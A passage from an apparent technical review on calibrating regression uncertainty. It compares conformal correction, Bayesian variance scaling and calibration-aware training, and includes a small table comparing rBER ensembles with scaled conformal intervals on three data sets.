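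The two approaches can also be combined, so that training determines the pattern of the spread and the correction sets its size. The figures from Tailor and colleagues give some support for this. Scaling the conformal intervals by a Bayesian variance made them 1% to 16% narrower on all four data sets above, with no loss of coverage.

Training can also take the later correction into account. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) recalibrates the forecasts at every training step and minimises the negative log-likelihood of the corrected forecast. It then recalibrates once more on held-out data. Compared with recalibration after ordinary training, this method improved the log-likelihood on most data sets and left the calibration error about the same. The gain was largest for networks that predict a single Gaussian. Each training step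 took nearly twice as long. Unlike the penalties in the 2023 study, this objective does not try to calibrate the uncorrected forecast, since only the corrected one will be used.

None of these studies tested rBER. A rough comparison with Tailor and colleagues' scaled conformal intervals is possible on three data sets, after dividing their widths by the full range of the targets:

| Data | rBER(0.05), coverage | rBER(0.05), width | Scaled conformal, coverage | Scaled conformal, width |
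|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Protein | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The conformal intervals were narrower on two of the three, even though they came from one network trained on half the data instead of 20 networks trained on all of it. The architectures also differ, so this comparison does not show which method is better.

A fair test would apply the same conformal correction to an ordinary ensemble and to ensembles trained with several values of λ, then compare the widths of the corrected intervals. The best λ would be the one that gives the narrowest intervals, since the correction ensures coverage for any λ. Choosing λ would require separate held-out data, because reusing the calibration set would break the coverage guarantee.
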